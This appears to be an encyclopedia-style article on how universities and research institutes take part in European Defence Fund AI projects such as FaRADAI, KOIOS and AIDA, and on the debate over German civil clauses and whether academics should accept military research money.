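# Universities and research organisations in European Defence Fund AI projects

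## What universities and research institutes do in the fund's AI projects

The European Defence Fund (EDF) is the European Union's programme for military research and development. Since 2021 it has paid groups of organisations from several countries to study, design and test military technology together, and much of that work involves artificial intelligence (AI). Arms makers such as Thales in France and Leonardo in Italy hold the most places in its projects. They work alongside universities and research institutes, which are bodies outside the universities that mainly do research, such as Fraunhofer in Germany and TNO in the Netherlands. EU papers call many of these institutes research and technology organisations, or RTOs. Some academics refuse this work on principle, while others argue that Europe needs it.

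### Budget, applicants and funding rates

The fund's legal basis is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697* (2021), which set aside €7.95 billion for 2021 to 2027, one third of it for research and two thirds for development. In *The European Defence Fund in detail*, the European Commission, the EU's executive, which runs the fund, now puts the total at nearly €7.3 billion. (The two parts on the same page still add up to about €8 billion, so the split seems to be the old one.)

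A university must apply for an ordinary project as part of a consortium of at least three organisations from three different countries, each either an EU member or Norway. The consortium carries out the project and appoints one member as coordinator to manage it and deal with the Commission. For disruptive technologies, which could make existing military equipment obsolete, the Commission accepts two organisations from two different countries. An organisation controlled by a government or company outside the EU and Norway can receive money only if its host country vouches for it.

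The fund supports research actions, which produce knowledge, and development actions, which take a technology further through design, prototyping and testing. Under the European Union's regulation, a research action must have "an exclusive focus on defence applications". A university therefore cannot describe a funded research project as civil, even if the results later have civil uses. The fund supports fundamental research only when it addresses a defence problem.

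The fund can cover all the eligible costs of a research action. For development actions, the basic rate is 20% for prototypes and 80% for testing and certification. Bonuses for including smaller companies, or for belonging to PESCO (a framework for defence cooperation between EU governments), can add up to 35 percentage points. The consortium has to show who will pay the rest, usually governments or the members themselves. A university without a defence ministry's backing can therefore join a research action more easily than a development action.

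Each member can add a flat 25% of its direct costs, excluding subcontracts, to cover overheads such as buildings, administration and security. It can claim its real overheads instead if national authorities already accept its accounts for similar defence work, which is more likely to help an arms company than a university. Members own the results they produce. Governments in the scheme get free access to a special report on each research action, for use by their armed forces, security and intelligence services.

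### The exclusion of autonomous weapons

Article 10(6) of the regulation bars funding for any technology that international law prohibits. It also bars funding for the development of lethal autonomous weapons "without the possibility for meaningful human control ..." in strikes against humans. Early warning systems and defensive countermeasures remain eligible.

This limit is real but narrow. It applies to weapons that strike people, so it doesn't cover a system that shoots down drones. It is less clear whether a strike on a crewed tank counts as a strike against humans. The rule also requires only the *possibility* of control, which is weaker than requiring a person to decide each time, and Article 2 defines 24 terms but not "meaningful human control". Software that identifies a vehicle in drone footage and leaves the decision to an operator is clearly eligible, and much of the AI work that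 academics do for the fund is broadly similar.

### Institutes take part often, single universities rarely

Daniel Fiott (2026), writing for the Centre for Security, Diplomacy and Strategy at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, counted how often organisations appeared in the 282 projects that the Commission selected from 2021 to 2025. Thales in France appeared most often, 105 times. Fraunhofer appeared 60 times, more than the arms makers Saab and Rheinmetall. TNO appeared 50 times, the Austrian Institute of Technology 47 and the CEA, France's atomic energy commission, 32. Of the 26 most frequent participants, 17 are companies, nine are research institutes and none is a university.

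Universities may take part without appearing on the list, which only includes organisations with at least 21 projects. A hundred universities with two projects each would not appear. The list also counts Fraunhofer as one organisation, however many of its institutes take part, but counts each university separately. It does show which organisations have the most experience. An institute that has been in 50 of these consortia presumably knows the partners, paperwork and security procedures far better than a computer science department joining its first.

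The pattern is much the same among coordinators, who usually also came up with the project, as Fiott notes. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision establishing the list of proposals selected for funding* (2025) lists the 60 projects that won grants in the 2024 round, out of 295 proposals. Research institutes coordinate 11 of them, with grants worth about €118 million, or 13% of the round's funding. TNO leads a project with a grant of €23.2 million, and Norway's defence research establishment, FFI, leads one with a grant of €28.5 million.

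Universities lead some EDF projects, but not the large ones. Three civilian universities each coordinate one project: Würzburg in Germany, Ioannina in Greece and the Complutense in Madrid. Their grants, which they share with their partners, total €11.6 million, about 1.3% of the round. All three won in calls for small research actions. Belgium's Royal Military Academy coordinates a fourth project. Two more universities, Eindhoven in the Netherlands and South East Technological University in Ireland, passed the evaluation but were placed on the reserve list because the money had run out.

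### FaRADAI and the idea of frugal AI

CERTH, a Greek research centre, coordinated the FaRADAI project, which ran from December 2022 to May 2026. The European Commission's factsheet on the project, *Frugal and Robust AI for Defence Advanced Intelligence* (2022), lists both the total cost and the maximum EU grant as €18.5 million, so the fund paid the full cost.

The project's 35 members come from 13 countries. Three are universities: Riga Technical University, the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid and Link Campus University in Italy. The fourth academic member is an Italian inter-university consortium for telecommunications. Nine are research institutes, including CERTH, Fraunhofer, TNO and the CEA. The other 22 are companies, including Leonardo, Rheinmetall, three Thales firms and small software houses. An equal split of the money would have given each member about €530,000 over three and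 a half years, though coordinators normally receive more and small partners less.

The project's subject was frugal learning, which the European Commission defines as a system's ability to adapt and learn from its surroundings, including from its user's corrections, at reasonable cost and without help from expert developers. Soldiers need such systems when they face new enemy equipment. A civilian image classifier can learn from millions of labelled photographs, but no such collection exists for an enemy vehicle that appeared last month, and the soldiers who first encounter it cannot retrain a neural network by hand.

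Developers have several standard ways round this. They can start from a model that has already learned general visual features from other data and adjust a small part of it with the few new examples. They can generate artificial examples in a simulator. They can also have the system prompt its user to label only the images for which its predictions are least certain, so that a few minutes of labelling improve it considerably.

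The Hungarian institute SZTAKI took on two parts of this work, according to ELKH, the Hungarian research network to which it belonged. It worked on algorithms that learn continuously from small amounts of data, and on methods that learn by themselves in simulated environments and produce explanations of their results. Both are recognisably academic computer science, and their military use might not be obvious from the algorithms alone. But ELKH also describes the project as proposing new AI for autonomous defence systems, and speaks of a demand for systems that adapt "without supervision or intervention". The Commission's definition, by contrast, counts the user's supervision as part of the learning, though the two descriptions may well refer to the same software.

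### KOIOS, and what a university earns from it

KOIOS, the second project, was smaller and more academic. It had 14 partners and about €10 million, according to *KOIOS*, the project page of Italy's University of Bergamo. CT Engineering, a Spanish company, coordinated it. Three partners were universities: Bergamo, Eindhoven and the University of the Bundeswehr in Munich, which belongs to the German armed forces. Six were research institutes, including the Barcelona Supercomputing Center and France's aerospace laboratory, ONERA. The other five were companies, three of them start-ups.

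The technical aims listed by the Barcelona Supercomputing Center include frugality, robustness and trustworthiness. A frugal system needs little data, computing power or energy. A robust system withstands attacks, such as a pattern painted on a vehicle that makes an image classifier mistake it for a lorry, or false examples slipped into the system's training data. A trustworthy system, in the project's sense, stays under human control and can explain its output, for instance by marking the parts of an image that led it to report a tank.

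These aims conflict somewhat. A system that learns from ten examples gives each one a lot of weight, so one false example does more harm than it would among a million. Small models can be easier to explain but less accurate. Universities like working out how much of one property to give up for another, which requires good measurements. Two of the four main outputs in the University of the Bundeswehr Munich's *Knowledge Extraction, Machine Learning and other AI approaches* address this problem: metrics for frugality, robustness and resilience, and experiments on a common protocol so that others can repeat them. The other two were a simulation framework and a set of use cases.

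The use cases are military, and UniBg groups them under three headings: situation awareness (automatic target recognition), command and control (support for commanders' decisions), and mission equipment (autonomous vehicles and predictive maintenance). Predictive maintenance, which estimates when a part will fail so that crews can replace it in time, would look the same in a civil airline, but target recognition is harder to describe in civil terms. A professor who joins such a consortium might work on only one of these, but they share methods and the grant funds both.

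Bergamo received €350,000, which was 3.5% of the total and about half the average of €714,000 across the 14 partners. Overheads are 25% of direct costs, so €70,000 of the grant covers overheads and €280,000 covers direct costs, or about €93,000 a year over 36 months. If a junior researcher costs the university between €45,000 and €60,000 a year including social contributions (a rough assumption for Italy), the grant pays for one and a half to two researchers for three years, or slightly fewer after spending on computers and travel to meetings.

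That is a normal size for a research grant but small by the standards of the arms industry. The other academic teams may not have been much bigger. Eindhoven University of Technology's *Knowledge Extraction, Machine Learning and other AI approaches* lists a principal investigator, Mykola Pechenizkiy, and two other researchers. A place in KOIOS therefore gave a university a few salaries, contact with military users and problems that civil funders seldom pose, but not enough money to transform a department's budget.

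### AIDA, a project closer to use

AIDA, from the 2023 round, is a development action with a quite different mix of members. The project builds prototype AI agents for cyber defence that act wholly or partly on their own at every stage of handling an attack on a military network. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Deployable Agent* (2024) puts the cost at €32.5 million over 42 months and the EU grant at no more than €26 million, or 80%, so the remaining €6.5 million must come from other sources.

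The European Commission's factsheet lists CR14, an Estonian foundation that runs training ranges for cyber defence, as the project's coordinator and two Thales companies as ordinary members. Trade press reports have named Thales as the leader, but the factsheet is the better authority on who held the role when the Commission selected the project. A coordinator's formal job is to deal with the Commission, so Thales may still direct much of the technical work, which would explain the press reports.

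| Project | Kind | EU funding | Universities | Research institutes | Companies | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaRADAI | Research action | €18.5 million | 3 | 9 | 22 | 1 inter-university consortium |
| KOIOS | Research action | about €10 million | 3 | 6 | 5 | none |
| AIDA | Development action | up to €26 million | 2 | 2 | 18 | CR14 and Romania's defence ministry |

Only four of AIDA's 24 members are universities or research institutes. They are two institutes, the Austrian Institute of Technology and Norway's FFI, and two universities, an engineering school in Porto and Poland's Military University of Technology. Three projects are too few to prove a rule, but the difference fits the funding rates. As work moves from algorithms towards a product an army might buy, companies have more reason to put in their own money and universities have less.

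### AI topics in the latest rounds

The Commission announced the results of the 2025 round in April 2026. Defense News' *EU pumps over 1 billion into defense R&D centered around Ukraine war* (2026) gives the total as €1.07 billion, as does Fiott, but its two parts, €675 million for development and €332 million for research, add up to €1.007 billion, so one of these figures probably has a wrong or missing digit.

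The European Commission's *EDF 2025 call results* lists close to €27 million for one explicitly AI-focused part of the round, a technological challenge on military chatbots (human-AI dialogue systems) that protect privacy. The call text, partly reproduced by FASI, an Italian site about public funding, mentions uses from intelligence to tactical operations and warns that current systems still present false information as fact. The €27 million is the minimum the round spends on AI, since projects under other headings, such as the AETHER drone, also depend on autonomy.

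The 2026 round includes another technological challenge, which is a contest with a shared test. It covers swarms of small robots and drones that use AI to spot threats to soldiers on the ground. In its *2026 call topic descriptions* (2025), the European Commission offers €23 million to the competing teams, at most €4.6 million each, and €7 million to a separate organiser. All sides first agree on how to measure performance. The organiser then prepares test data while the teams build their systems. It runs the systems on that data and in field trials, scores them and shares the results. The cycle takes about a year and then repeats. Most of this work is careful measurement, which many research institutes do routinely. For example, two people independently label the same part of the data so that the organiser can check how far they agree.

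The other AI topic in the 2026 round offers €16 million for a framework in which armed forces could build and test AI for planning and training. Applicants have to tackle at least two of four problems. One is generating possible courses of action for a commander, using software agents that learn by trial and error in simulated battles. Another is teamwork between soldiers and AI, including how soldiers cope when the AI fails. A human operator must have the final say in high-risk decisions, which is a stricter requirement than Article 10(6).

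Competition for this money is growing. The 2025 round funded 57 of 410 proposals, about one in seven, compared with one in five the year before. The European Commission received 612 proposals for 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU Defence Fund sees record project proposals under 2026 funding calls* (2026), and Ukrainian organisations could apply for the first time. One of the 2026 calls offers €35 million for technology in any area of defence and is open only to small companies and research organisations. In that call, the Commission caps research organisations' share of each grant at 40% and requires a small company to be the coordinator.

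## The case for refusing military research: civil clauses and researchers' objections

Some academics argue that universities should take no money from the fund, even as more organisations compete for it each year. Some reject all military research. Others would help defend their country but refuse to work on weapons that choose their own targets, or object to the EU paying for arms. In Germany, more than 70 universities and research institutions have a civil clause (Zivilklausel), a rule that commits their research to peaceful or civil purposes. In late 2026 the University of Kassel rewrote its clause, and politicians in Bremen set out to abolish the one there.

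### Objections to all military research

The Science4Peace Forum, a group of mostly physicists, makes one of the fullest recent cases for refusing military research in *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (Altmann, Amaldi et al., 2025). The paper begins with German history. The technical university in Berlin helped to develop the V2 rockets that Germany fired at London and Antwerp. When it reopened in 1946, the occupying powers banned military research there, and its senate reaffirmed the ban in 1991. On this view, a university has a duty to peace regardless of what the government of the day wants from it.

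The group also argues that civil research builds trust between hostile countries. CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has hosted teams from India and Pakistan, and from Iran and the United States. Its founding convention rules out "work for military requirements". Alexander Glazov, a physicist at DESY, a research centre in Hamburg, credits Gorbachev's scientific advisers with helping to end the Cold War. But scientific cooperation does not always prevent war. Russia invaded Ukraine even though it had paid about 27% of the construction costs of the European XFEL, an X-ray laser that DESY operates.

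Another argument for refusing is that a researcher who improves a military system shares responsibility for its use but has no control over what armed forces do with it. FONAS, an association of German-speaking researchers who work on disarmament, says that without civil clauses each scientist has to make the ethical decision alone, while military work increasingly brings grants and career advancement. Refusing can be awkward, especially for a doctoral student paid from their professor's grant. Some signatories of a quantum physicists' manifesto against military research have chosen to stay anonymous, according to the International Peace Bureau's *Quantum Scientists Publish Manifesto Against the Militarization of Research*.

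Secrecy is another objection, because armies need to keep some things from their enemies, while scientists are supposed to publish their results and work with anyone competent. John Ellis, a physicist at King's College London, recalls that CERN broke off talks with one institute that worked on military lasers and another that worked on ballistic missiles. CERN does work with some institutes that also do military research, but only with civilian groups that are fenced off from it. Glazov adds that military work would make DESY, which is in the middle of Hamburg, a target for hackers and, in a war, possibly a lawful target for attack.

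These worries apply more to a large shared laboratory than to an AI group, which can keep one project's data on a separate server. But FONAS also warns that security rules could shut out foreign researchers, which would hurt a computer science department that recruits internationally.

The last argument is about money. Altmann and colleagues expect less to remain for civil research as governments raise defence spending from 2% of GDP towards 3.5% or even 5%. Universities short of money would then drop their civil clauses to get military grants. Jonathan Beullens, who wrote their chapter on German clauses, concludes that scientists aren't truly free if they need military money to keep working. A single EDF grant gives a university little reason to drop its clause, since Bergamo's share of KOIOS paid for about two researchers, so the pressure would have to come from a broader shift in public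 funding.

Much of the case for refusing depends on what one thinks prevents wars. Rovelli, Del Santo and Vidotto (2025) write in *Scientists against rearmament*, "Abrupt militarization does not preserve peace; it leads to war." Someone who thinks a well-armed Europe deters Russia could accept everything above about secrecy and responsibility and still join an EDF project to keep the peace.

### Objections to autonomous weapons

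A researcher can support national defence and still refuse to help build a weapon that selects and attacks people by itself. Scientists for Global Responsibility's *1000 researchers and scientists oppose the European Defence Fund* (2019) warned that the fund would pay for armed drones and "killer robots", because up to 10% of its budget would go to disruptive technologies. The 2021 regulation met part of this objection by excluding lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control from funding.

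Pere Brunet of the Centre Delàs, a peace research institute in Barcelona, wants to know whether the system in each project can react to unexpected situations on its own, and how. Brunet (2024) argues in *The European Defence Fund* that AI systems are not fully reliable, reproducible or explainable, so it may be hard to hold anyone to account when civilians die. He wants independent civilian experts to examine all the AI in the fund's projects.

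This objection is narrower than the Science4Peace Forum's. It applies to target recognition and autonomous vehicles but hardly to predictive maintenance, and KOIOS covered all three. A researcher who holds it needs enough information about each project to see what the consortium is building.

### Objections to the EDF itself

Researchers for Peace, a campaign by eight peace and science organisations, opposed the fund before it was established. Its pledge, printed in full in the International Peace Bureau's *EU Money for military research?*, calls on the EU to stop funding military research. The campaigners argue that this funding would divert resources from health and the environment, and that it would fuel arms races and exports to repressive regimes. The European Network Against Arms Trade's *Over 700 researchers call on colleagues to speak out* (2018) announced the campaign's launch in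 June 2018. By the day of the European Parliament's vote in April 2019, the pledge had 1,035 signatories from 25 countries, according to The Brussels Times' *Academics oppose European military research programme*.

The pledge is a demand on the EU. Despite its name, it doesn't commit signatories to turning down grants, so they could join an EDF consortium without breaking their word. A thousand signatories are also a small fraction of Europe's researchers, though people who never saw the pledge may well agree with it.

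The Centre Delàs and ENAAT jointly published Brunet's study of the fund's secrecy (dated December 2024 in the imprint but 2025 on ENAAT's *Publications* page). ENAAT's *Opacity and ethical shortfalls in first EDF projects* summarises the complaints: too little openness about how the Commission applies ethical guidelines, how it reviews projects and what the technology does, and too little control over unmanned systems that use AI.

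The most concrete evidence comes from ENAAT's request in May 2024 for all documents on the legal and ethical review of the 101 projects funded in the first two rounds. The Commission replied that the request covered four general documents. One, the guide for applicants, was already public, and the Commission refused to release the other three, saying that doing so would seriously undermine its decision-making. ENAAT appealed, and on 1 August the Commission's Secretariat-General ordered the department that runs the fund to release them. They were two guidance notes on international humanitarian law and a description of the fund's methodology. Brunet found little in them beyond lists of treaties and references.

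The Commission gave way on the general rules, but outsiders still could not see how reviewers had applied them to any one project. Brunet's other main criticism is that reviewers rely on applicants' assessments of their own projects, which he calls "a box-ticking exercise". That is a serious weakness if reviewers have no other evidence. He also argues that the checks were lax because the Commission excluded no company from the 2021 round. This is less convincing, since the Commission would also have excluded no company if none deserved it.

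The study looks closely at six projects that each received a grant of more than €40 million and together received 34% of the 2021 round's money. They include work on a patrol ship, armoured vehicles and fighter cockpits. The six are much larger than the projects that universities lead, and none is mainly about AI, though Brunet calls them representative of the fund's technologies.

Brunet also objects to how the fund began. It resulted from a 2016 report by a 16-member group, which included six people from arms companies, one from the industry's lobby and two from research institutes with military programmes. This objection is specific to the EDF, so a researcher who accepts it could still work for her own country's defence ministry.

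### How a civil clause works

A civil clause can appear in a state's higher education law, a university's basic statutes, a senate resolution or a mission statement. Hochschule Bremen, a university of applied sciences, adopted its clause as a senate resolution. In the text, reproduced in junge Welt's *Beschluß* (2012), the senate rejects taking part in projects with a military use or aim and calls on members to refuse such topics and funding.

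A civil clause applies only to the institution that adopted it, and sometimes only to part of that institution. The nuclear research centre in Karlsruhe has had one since 1956. It later merged with the city's university, which had none, to form the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. According to Hochschulen für den Frieden's *Bestehende Zivilklauseln* (2018), the clause still applied only to the nuclear side, so colleagues at the same institute could be under different rules.

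For the same reason, a university's clause doesn't bind Fraunhofer, a separate organisation with 60 places in EDF projects, even in cities where the university has a strict clause. Altmann and colleagues note that the German defence ministry has paid for military research at Fraunhofer since the mid-1950s. Many Fraunhofer directors are also university professors, and they can presumably do research at the institute that a clause discourages at the university. Some objectors can accept that. Glazov would rather see military research in dedicated facilities, away from large cities, than at DESY.

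Enforcement is weak. Until November 2026, Kassel's sanction was to withhold additional university money from researchers whose project broke the clause. This would have little effect on a team whose costs the EDF covers in full.

The choice between "peaceful" and "civil" also matters, because a researcher who believes in deterrence can sincerely call a defence project peaceful but cannot call an EDF research action civil.

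No civil clause is known to have stopped an EDF project. The clauses may have deterred some professors from applying, which would leave no record, but there is no good evidence of how often this happens. Germany's largest research participant in the fund is not covered by the clauses.

### Bremen

The University of Bremen adopted its clause in 1986 as a voluntary commitment. *Zeitenwende an Bremer Hochschulen* (Böhm, 2026) calls it the first German university to do so. The Berlin ban was older, but the Allies had imposed it. In January 2012, after months of debate, the university's senate confirmed the commitment by a very large majority (Streibl, 2012, *Bremer Universität bestätigt Zivilklausel*).

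Disputes over work with the arms industry continued, and in 2015 Bremen's state parliament put the principle into law. Under the *Bremisches Hochschulgesetz*, universities pursue exclusively peaceful purposes in research and teaching, and state and outside funding "should" go only to projects that serve those purposes. The law covers EDF grants because they are outside funding, but "should" in German statutes normally allows exceptions in unusual cases. The amending act in Gesetzblatt Bremen (2015) also added a separate section on civil clauses.

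The conservative CDU has been trying to get rid of the clause for some time. In April 2024 the CDU-Fraktion Bremen's *Zeitenwende auch im Land Bremen wagen* (2024) argued that Russia's attack on Ukraine had made the ban on military research and funding outdated. In May 2025 the party asked the state government to commission an expert report on how the clause affects research and civil-military cooperation. It had received no reply by late July, so it submitted a formal question about the delay, which appears in the Bremer Senat's *Bislang keine Antwort* (2025).

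On 3 December 2026 the CDU and the liberal FDP jointly announced that they want to abolish the clause and plan to go to court over it. Böhm reports that Henrike Müller, the Green politician who proposed the 2015 law and is now the state's science senator, also wants to abolish it. The law remains in force for now.

### Kassel

Kassel's clause began as a student initiative and entered the university's basic statutes in 2013. It committed research and teaching exclusively to peaceful goals, stated that they should fulfil civil purposes, and directed research, especially the development of technical systems, towards civil use. The old and new texts appear in full on *Für eine starke Zivilklausel an der Uni Kassel*, the website of Zivile Universität Kassel, a staff initiative that defended the clause.

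The new version commits the university to preserving peace, avoiding war and strengthening democracy. Researchers are to be aware of how hard it is to separate civil from potentially military uses, and to contribute to peaceful coexistence by acting responsibly. The university is to support them through an "orderly procedure". The word "civil" now appears only in the sentence about the difficulty of separating the two uses. An EDF research action clearly did not fit the old text, but a researcher could defend one under the new text as a contribution to peace.

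The senate had to approve the change twice. It first did so in June 2026, but after protests it postponed the second vote from July to 4 November. In the meantime, 82% of voters in a student ballot chose to keep the clause. Zivile Uni Kassel's *Zivilklausel Uni Kassel* (2026), a press release from two days before the senate's second vote, reports this result without the turnout. Hundreds of staff, including nearly 50 of the university's 319 professors (about 15%), had also signed a petition for a stronger clause.

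The University of Kassel's senate approved the new text of its civil clause on 4 November (dpa-AFX, *Uni Kassel ändert Zivilklausel*, 2026), and the protests continued. Students occupied a lecture hall, and the university had the police clear it. According to Kaya's *Kassels Studierende stellen sich gegen die Kriegsmaschine* (2026), in the socialist magazine Jacobin, the police used force.

The staff initiative calls the process undemocratic. Professors hold nine of the senate's 17 seats, while the 21,131 students hold three. This is normal in Germany, where the constitutional court has required since 1973 that professors have the decisive say on research matters. The initiative's complaint about timing is stronger, because the senate discussed the change internally for months and shared the new wording with the university only a few weeks before the planned final vote.

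Stephan Theobald, the senate's speaker, later gave his reasons in Universität Kassel's podcast episode *Zivilklausel*, speaking only for himself. He is a hydraulic engineer who has never done arms research and does not intend to. His first reason was freedom of research. He said people had understood the old clause as a ban, but the German constitution lets researchers choose their own subjects, so a university's statutes can only ask them to avoid military research. He said the same freedom would protect him if a future minister told him to stop studying climate change.

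People did misunderstand the clause. Just before the vote, Hog (2026) wrote in *Zivilklauseln unter Druck* that it forbade arms research. But if the clause could not forbid anything, it did not restrict anyone's freedom either, and the senate removed only a moral appeal, which the clause's supporters valued.

Theobald's second reason was dual-use research, whose results can serve both civil and military ends. A thermal camera on a drone can find people lost in a forest or soldiers whom someone wants to attack, he said, so the camera itself is neither civil nor military. Stefan Stache, who represents the trade union list in the senate, had already answered the general argument in the staff initiative's press release before the vote. He said that armies' use of civil goods is nothing new. He judges research by its purpose, which can still be civil or military.

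Stache's argument is stronger for EDF projects. Theobald's example applies to a camera developed with general research money, before anyone has settled its use. In an EDF research action, the consortium has to state a military purpose before it receives any money. A university that wants to refuse money for military purposes can therefore easily recognise EDF funding, whether or not the underlying AI methods differ.

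Theobald also said that many supporters of the old clause don't think deterrence helps preserve peace. That disagreement probably divides the two sides more deeply than the wording of the statutes does.

### Bavaria and the constitution

Bavaria's 2024 law, by contrast, encourages universities to cooperate with the armed forces and forbids civil clauses. A court has since ruled on the law. As quoted in the left-wing newspaper junge Welt, the court said the ban prevents a university from using a civil clause to stop the owner of an invention from also putting it to military use, but does not entitle the military to take researchers' results.

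On this reading, the law protects researchers who want to do military work without forcing others to join them. A Bavarian professor can still decline an EDF project, but her university can't adopt a rule asking all its members to do so. The University of Würzburg, in Bavaria, coordinates an EDF project, though nothing suggests that the law played any part in this.

Whether a state may impose a civil clause is still disputed. The joint committee on security-relevant research, set up by the German Research Foundation (DFG) and the national academy Leopoldina, has warned that such clauses may conflict with freedom of research under Article 5 of the German constitution. According to Altmann and colleagues, the committee relied on a paper by a junior legal scholar, and whether a clause is constitutional depends on its wording and on whether it is part of a law or a voluntary declaration. Bremen's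 law seems more open to challenge than Kassel's old statutes, because in Bremen the state itself restricts research. The CDU and FDP are planning a suit that could bring a ruling.

### Ethics committees as an alternative

Many German universities now have a committee for the ethics of security-relevant research (KEF), which examines projects one at a time. Dreyer (2026), in *Militärforschung*, interviewed Britta Siegmund, a vice-president of the DFG and co-chair of the joint committee, about how these committees work. The scientist in charge is responsible for a project and can submit it to the committee if she sees a danger in it. Universities can also ask for advice when deciding whether to support a project.

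The joint committee's definition of what should cause concern covers only knowledge, products or technologies that a third party could use *directly* to do significant harm to humanity, life, dignity or democracy. Siegmund says that little research meets such a strict test. The idea grew out of a 2012 dispute over experiments that made viruses more dangerous, and it suits such experiments well because the fear is that the wrong people will get hold of the results.

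EDF projects are meant for European armies, and objectors fear that intended use rather than misuse by third parties. A committee that looks for such misuse could therefore approve a target recognition system that a civil clause would rule out. A committee can also draw distinctions that a clause can't, such as between target recognition and the predictive maintenance of ambulances.

The effect of a review depends largely on who must apply and whether its decisions are binding. If only scientists who already have doubts submit their projects, the projects of those without doubts go unreviewed. Before the vote, the Kassel staff initiative asked for a commission elected by all groups at the university, with its own budget and the power to make binding decisions. It would have worked alongside the old clause. Statewatch's *300 academics call for halt to EU research funding* reports a similar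 demand for binding decisions "not reliant on individual researchers". The "orderly procedure" in Kassel's new text could become a binding review of this kind, or it could remain voluntary advice.

### Objections in Spain and Belgium

Outside Germany, recent protests have often been about a project's partners. In Spain, students have protested against universities that take part in EU-funded projects with Israeli arms companies such as Israel Aerospace Industries. Agustín Sabio Vera, who wrote the chapter on Spain for Altmann and colleagues, cites press investigations that found money from the EDF and Horizon Europe, the EU's main civil research programme, had in some cases benefited companies whose technology is reportedly used in Gaza. He doesn't separate the two programmes, so it is unclear how much of the protest concerns the EDF.

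Since December 2024, the Université catholique de Louvain in Belgium has reviewed all its international collaborations, including EU-funded ones. It reportedly vetoes or interrupts those that could have military uses and include partners from countries it considers problematic on human rights or international law, currently Iran, Israel and Russia. An EDF consortium with only French, German and Italian members would pass this test, but a strict civil clause would rule it out.

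## The case for taking part, and the dispute over separate civil and military funds

Supporters of the fund usually begin with Russia's war on Ukraine. In July 2026, representatives of national governments endorsed the Council of the EU's *Programme for agile and rapid defence innovation (AGILE)* (2026), a draft law on fast grants for small defence companies. Its preamble calls the war a threat to the Union and names AI among the technologies "playing a decisive role in maintaining strategic advantage and ensuring credible deterrence". On this view, an academic who improves a target recognition system is helping to prevent a war. Rovelli and other opponents of rearmament expect such work to make war more likely.

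The war has also changed ideas about how fast military technology must develop. In *EDF 2.0* (2026), Paul Taylor of the European Policy Centre, a think tank in Brussels, describes how Ukrainian engineers work alongside frontline units so that industry can field new versions of its weapons within weeks. The example supports quick testing more than it supports a project like FaRADAI, which took three and a half years. But Taylor also says that research needs time, and that in the rush to supply armies "the needs of today crowd out the needs of tomorrow".

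Supporters also want Europe to rely less on other countries' technology. The EDF's limits on foreign-controlled organisations serve this aim, and Taylor reports that many scientists like them, because joint work with American partners can bring the results under US arms export rules. Two analysts at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, one of them a former Brussels representative of the British arms maker BAE Systems, have argued that the limits make some projects riskier or even unviable. Taylor answers that the Trump administration's hostility to the EU makes the limits unlikely to change, but this political forecast doesn't show that the analysts are wrong. In AI, the limits can't end the reliance on foreign technology, since a consortium that owns all its results may still have trained its models on American-designed chips.

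Another argument for taking part is that arms makers know how to build aircraft and radars, but much of machine learning comes from universities and civilian companies. Taylor thinks the defence industry therefore needs research institutions and small companies. The claim is most convincing for unsolved problems like those KOIOS worked on, such as learning from ten images or measuring how well a system resists attack. It is weaker for routine software, which Thales and Leonardo can presumably write themselves.

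The EDF offers researchers money and partners. According to Taylor, it provides 15% of all defence research and development funding in the EU but about half of the funding for joint projects, so a university that wants to do defence work with foreign partners has few other places to apply. He writes that smaller participants have welcomed the chance to work with larger organisations but complain that they can publish little of what they find.

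Some university leaders defend taking part as a matter of academic freedom. CESAER (2024), an association of more than 50 universities of science and technology, wants each university to decide for itself how to contribute to defence, and accepts that some will work on military technology and others will adopt a civil clause.

### What the research institutes ask for

The institutes have gone further than the universities. EDRIN is a network of nine research institutes with long experience of defence work, and EARTO represents more than 350 institutes of all kinds. In July 2026 they jointly protested against proposed cuts to EU defence research. Their paper *The future of European Defence RD&I* (2026) calls such research the foundation of Europe's future military capabilities and its technological sovereignty. The networks argue that institutes are especially useful because they take ideas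 from the laboratory, develop them until they work, test them and help industry put them into military service.

That fits the testing work in the EDF's AI contests. But the networks give no example of a technology that reached soldiers faster because an institute was involved, and they represent organisations that would receive the money. EDF projects could not provide much evidence either. Taylor notes that none had finished by the time of the Commission's evaluation in June 2025.

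The networks' most specific complaint is about the European Competitiveness Fund, a much larger fund that the Commission wants to set up from 2028 and that would take over defence research. The proposal would end full reimbursement of research costs and pay only 50% of development costs. The networks call this a "double funding gap". They want full reimbursement to remain possible for research, and non-profit organisations to be reimbursed up to 100% for development, as the civil programme Horizon Europe already allows.

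AIDA, the cyber defence project, shows how much this could matter. The EDF pays up to €26 million of its €32.5 million cost. At a flat 50%, the members and their governments would have to find €16.25 million instead of €6.5 million. A company might hope to earn its part back from sales, but an institute or a university usually can't. (For prototypes, 50% would be more than the EDF's present basic rate of 20%, though slightly less than the maximum with bonuses. So the change would not be a cut for everyone.)

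The two networks also want governments to use the results of grant-funded projects only for non-commercial and non-competitive purposes, and to negotiate separately for any other use. They want excellence to be the main criterion for awards.

### Should civil research be open to military aims?

Almost all of these supporters want a dedicated fund for defence research, but they disagree about whether Horizon Europe should stay civil. Article 7(1) of the Horizon Europe regulation requires projects to focus exclusively on civil applications. The rule covers a project's purpose, so it doesn't stop an arms company from later adapting a method that a university has published.

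Taylor wants the Commission to abolish this rule and treat research as "dual use by default", so that Horizon could also fund work with possible military applications. He argues that many technologies now serve both civil and military purposes, so the EU would get more security for the money it already spends on science. He also wants Horizon's successor to issue special calls for dual-use technologies, and he wants small defence companies to have access to the EU's civilian test facilities.

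He would not merge everything, however, because defence research involves secrets and national arms industries. He would protect a separate budget for it inside the European Competitiveness Fund and keep the present split between research and development. The Commission could promise money for several years at a time, because universities and small companies cannot plan around annual budgets. Industry would join at the research stage and universities would stay involved during development, which would help technologies move between the two stages even when secrecy prevents researchers from publishing.

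EDRIN and EARTO lean towards the same view. They call Horizon Europe "a crucial link in the defence innovation pipeline" and welcome the attention to dual use in its successor, but they don't explicitly ask for an end to the civil-only rule.

CESAER takes the other side in *Clarifying and optimising civil, dual-use and defence research and innovation* (2026), published the day before Taylor's paper. It strongly welcomes efforts to bring more universities into the EDF. But it wants the EU to fund additional defence research through the EDF without taking money from Horizon's successor (FP10) or weakening that programme's civil focus.

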